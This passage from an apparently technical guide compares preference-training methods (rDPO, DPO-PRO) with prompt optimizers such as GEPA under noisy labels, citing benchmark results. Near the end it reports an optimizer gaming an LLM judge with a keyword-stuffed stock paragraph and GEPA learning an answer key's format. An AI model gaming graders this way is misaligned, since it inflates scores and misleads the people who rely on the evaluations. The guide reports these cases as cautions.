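*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) proposes a different correction, called rDPO, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* writes as

[(1 − ε) × loss as labelled − ε × loss reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

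This method applies the backward correction for random grading errors to pairs. With ε = 0.2, the weights are 1.33 and −0.33. Averaged over random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on correct labels. In the rDPO paper's tests, the method performed better under noise than ordinary DPO or label smoothing. However, the corrected loss on any single pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so it doesn't stop a model from memorising individual labels.

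Both methods need a value for ε. The guide suggests 5% to 20% covers most real annotation. If two raters each make random errors at rate ε, they agree on a share (1 − ε)² + ε² of pairs. The contractors in the InstructGPT study by Ouyang and colleagues agreed 72.6% of the time, which would imply an ε of about 16%. This estimate assumes every disagreement is a mistake, which is often untrue.

rDPO's bigger assumption is that errors are random. Like the corrections for graders, it can strengthen a bias that raters share, such as a preference for longer answers. Ye and colleagues warn that methods built for random errors may not suit their setting, where errors came from faulty reasoning or social bias and tended to be systematic.

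Another variant, DPO-PRO, trains for the worst case within a range of plausible preferences instead of assuming a fixed error rate. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tested it on turning health workers' instructions into reward functions. With heavy noise, three settings of DPO-PRO earned average rewards of 447 to 500, versus 400 for ordinary DPO. With light noise, all three did worse than ordinary DPO, at 656 to 713 versus 729. Because a "robust" version can do worse, ordinary DPO is worth keeping as a baseline.

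### Improving the prompt from written feedback

A grade of 0 tells a model that an answer failed, while a reviewer's note that "this post quotes abuse in order to report it" also explains why. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, uses such notes to rewrite a prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe the loop:

1. Score the starting prompt on a validation set.
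2. Pick a prompt from the pool and run it on a few training examples, three by default.
3. Show a language model the prompt, the outputs, the scores and any written feedback, and ask it to diagnose the failures and revise the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same examples and discard it if the score doesn't improve.
5. Otherwise, score it on the validation set and add it to the pool.
6. When the budget runs out, return the prompt with the best average validation score.

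The feedback can be a compiler error, a list of failed rubric criteria or a person's explanation of a grade.

"Pareto" refers to how GEPA picks prompts in step 2. For each validation question, it records which prompts scored highest. It drops any prompt that another one dominates, then picks one of the rest at random, with odds proportional to the number of questions on which each leads. If one prompt leads on 50 questions and another on 10, GEPA picks the second about one time in six, even if its average score is low, because it may contain a useful rule that the first one lacks. In tests on four tasks, this method scored 6.4 points higher than always revising the best prompt.

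Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3-8B. All the scores are percentages:

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several searches) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
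| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks, but more than 90% of its net advantage came from HotpotQA and HoVer. In HotpotQA, the starting prompt for the second search listed only the input and output fields. GEPA's version included an instruction to look for whatever the first search had missed. A prompt can supply this kind of missing information very quickly. GRPO did better on the AIME problems, where the model had to improve its reasoning.

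According to the paper, GEPA used up to 35 times fewer rollouts (graded runs of the system) than GRPO. That figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts and GRPO used 24,000. Over its whole search, GEPA averaged 3,936 rollouts per task, about a sixth as many as GRPO.

### What later tests found

A stronger version of GRPO might have narrowed the gap. In *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (2025), changing how GRPO groups its runs and tuning its settings raised a search score on HoVer from 71.0 to 75.3. The gain shows that GRPO's results depend on how it is set up, though these scores aren't comparable with those in the table, which use a different measure.

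In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) reran GEPA on the same six tasks and found a similar benefit, with Qwen3-8B's average rising from 51.1% to 62.5%. But the starting scores were quite different, and the unoptimized prompt scored 47.3% on AIME-2025, well above the 38.0% that Agrawal and colleagues reported after GRPO training. Test set-up can evidently change scores as much as training does, and Chen did not rerun GRPO.

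Chen also tried a much simpler method, in which a language model wrote many prompts, each based on a few random examples. Software scored the prompts on validation data, and Chen kept the best one. With GPT-4.1-mini, this matched GEPA's average accuracy in a single run, using 55% fewer rollouts and costing $7.70 per task instead of $11.34. GEPA was still 6 points better on HotpotQA, and it also did better on LiveBench-Math. A team could run the simple search first and move to GEPA if the results are disappointing.

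Other tests suggest when GEPA is likely to fail:

- On a small budget, it may never get started. With 250 calls, 15 of 21 runs in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) returned the original prompt. With 1,000 calls, only 5% did.
- On varied reasoning problems, *p1* (2026) found that it stayed close to the untrained model's score and seemed to memorise its examples.
- In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), it improved Qwen3-8B at noughts and crosses, but the model still played well below a simple program. Its games against one opponent also became repetitive, falling from 96 different games in 200 to 6.

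*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used GEPA to search for a prompt that would make a model endorse people's actions about as often as other people do. On each of 1,000 training examples, the model scored 1 if its verdict matched that of one human reply. After about 8,000 scored answers, GEPA had not found a prompt better than the original. One person's verdict is a noisy target, and no prompt can help the model predict which person replied. Using the share of people who endorse an action as the target might work better, but the experiment didn't test that.

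Teams that have comparisons but no scores can use *PrefPO* (2026), which improves prompts using judgements about which of two outputs is better. It averaged 0.875 on nine tasks, against 0.870 for GEPA. That difference is negligible, but PrefPO needs less preparation, and a version without any labels did about as well on six of the tasks.

### How a prompt can learn bad labels

Random label errors affect prompt search mainly by making good prompts harder to recognise. In a task with two labels, if 10% of the validation labels are wrong at random, a true accuracy gap of 5 points between two prompts shrinks to 4 on average. The better prompt still tends to score higher, given enough validation examples.

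When a team tests prompts on few examples, luck can determine which one scores best. Suppose 20 prompts are all 80% accurate and the team tests each on 300 questions. If their scores vary independently, the best one will appear to be about 84% accurate. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) reports a similar drop for its own prompt optimizer, which gained 7.9 points on validation data but 5.2 on new questions.

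Wrong labels in the feedback may matter less than one would expect. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested optimizers related to GEPA on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic. They replaced the correct answers in the feedback with wrong or random ones and found no significant loss of accuracy. They attribute this to the optimizers mostly learning general advice, such as to reason step by step or keep answers short, and rarely using the content of a particular question.

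Accuracy fell on the arithmetic task when the validation answers were also wrong. Melcer and colleagues ran only five trials of each version with a validation step, so they could have missed similar harm on the other two tasks. A team with few trustworthy labels should still put them in the validation set first, since that set is used to choose the final prompt.

GEPA is probably more exposed to bad feedback than those optimizers, because it instructs the language model to copy facts from the feedback into the prompt. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, measured the effect of that instruction by adding it to a simpler optimizer. It raised accuracy from 37.2% to 85.6% on a task that involved sorting bank customers' questions into 12 categories whose names appeared only in the feedback. On a translation task where the prompt already listed the categories, it lowered accuracy by 6.1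 points.

GEPA can copy reviewers' mistakes as readily as their correct judgments. If reviewers have missed a coded slur, their feedback may lead GEPA to write into the prompt that the term is acceptable. As with learned criteria, validation labels from the same reviewers won't reveal the problem.

Optimizers can also exploit a judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge gave high scores to explanations that used certain keywords. The optimizer rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a stock paragraph full of those keywords. The score rose, although the paragraph added nothing. The judge had matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 cases used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54.

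Prompt optimization can produce rules that are useful only on the test. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), the prompt optimizer GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 85.2% to 90.8%, partly by learning the answer key's format. Knowing the format helps if the product needs the same one, but it doesn't make the model better at mathematics.

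Somebody can read the prompt and delete a bad line, as with a list of learned rules. GEPA's prompts may run to several pages, so the team should ask for the reason behind each specific rule and check it against the policy. The team should also repeat the tests when it changes models. Prompts that Agrawal and colleagues optimized for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9 points, but in *Beyond the Answer* (2026), handwritten prompts sometimes beat GEPA's on models other than the one used for the search.

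### Choosing between the methods

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares the effects of using a faulty score to train a model's weights, choose among its outputs, or revise its prompt. All three methods can exploit the fault, so every method below needs a final check by people or tests not involved in the optimization. The tolerance ratings are rough because they draw on experiments with different models and tasks.

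| Method | Supervision needed | Tolerance of random error | Tolerance of systematic error | Cost | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules in a prompt | A policy and labelled examples for testing | High | Low, but people can see and fix a bad rule | Very low | The model can already do the task once it knows the policy |
| GEPA or a simpler prompt search | Scored examples, ideally with written reasons | Fair to high with a large, clean validation set | Low, but people can read the result | Low; about $8 to $11 per task in Chen's tests | The model lacks information that feedback can supply |
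| SFT | Example answers | Fair | Low; the model copies recurring errors | Moderate; one training run | Good examples but unreliable ratings |
| Iterative label refinement | Example answers and comparisons | Fair to high | Fair if the comparisons catch errors in the examples, otherwise low | Moderate to high; repeated training and comparison | Weak examples, but raters who recognise a better answer |
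| DPO | Pairs of better and worse answers | Low to fair; needs a strong penalty | Low | Moderate; no separate reward model | Reliable comparisons |
| Noise-tolerant DPO | The same pairs, often with an estimated error rate | Fair to high if the assumptions hold | Low | About the same as DPO | Mostly random labelling errors |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning | A grader that can score every sampled answer | Fair to high while the grader favours good answers | Very low; training amplifies whatever scores well | High; up to millions of graded answers | A reliable grader and a model that sometimes succeeds |
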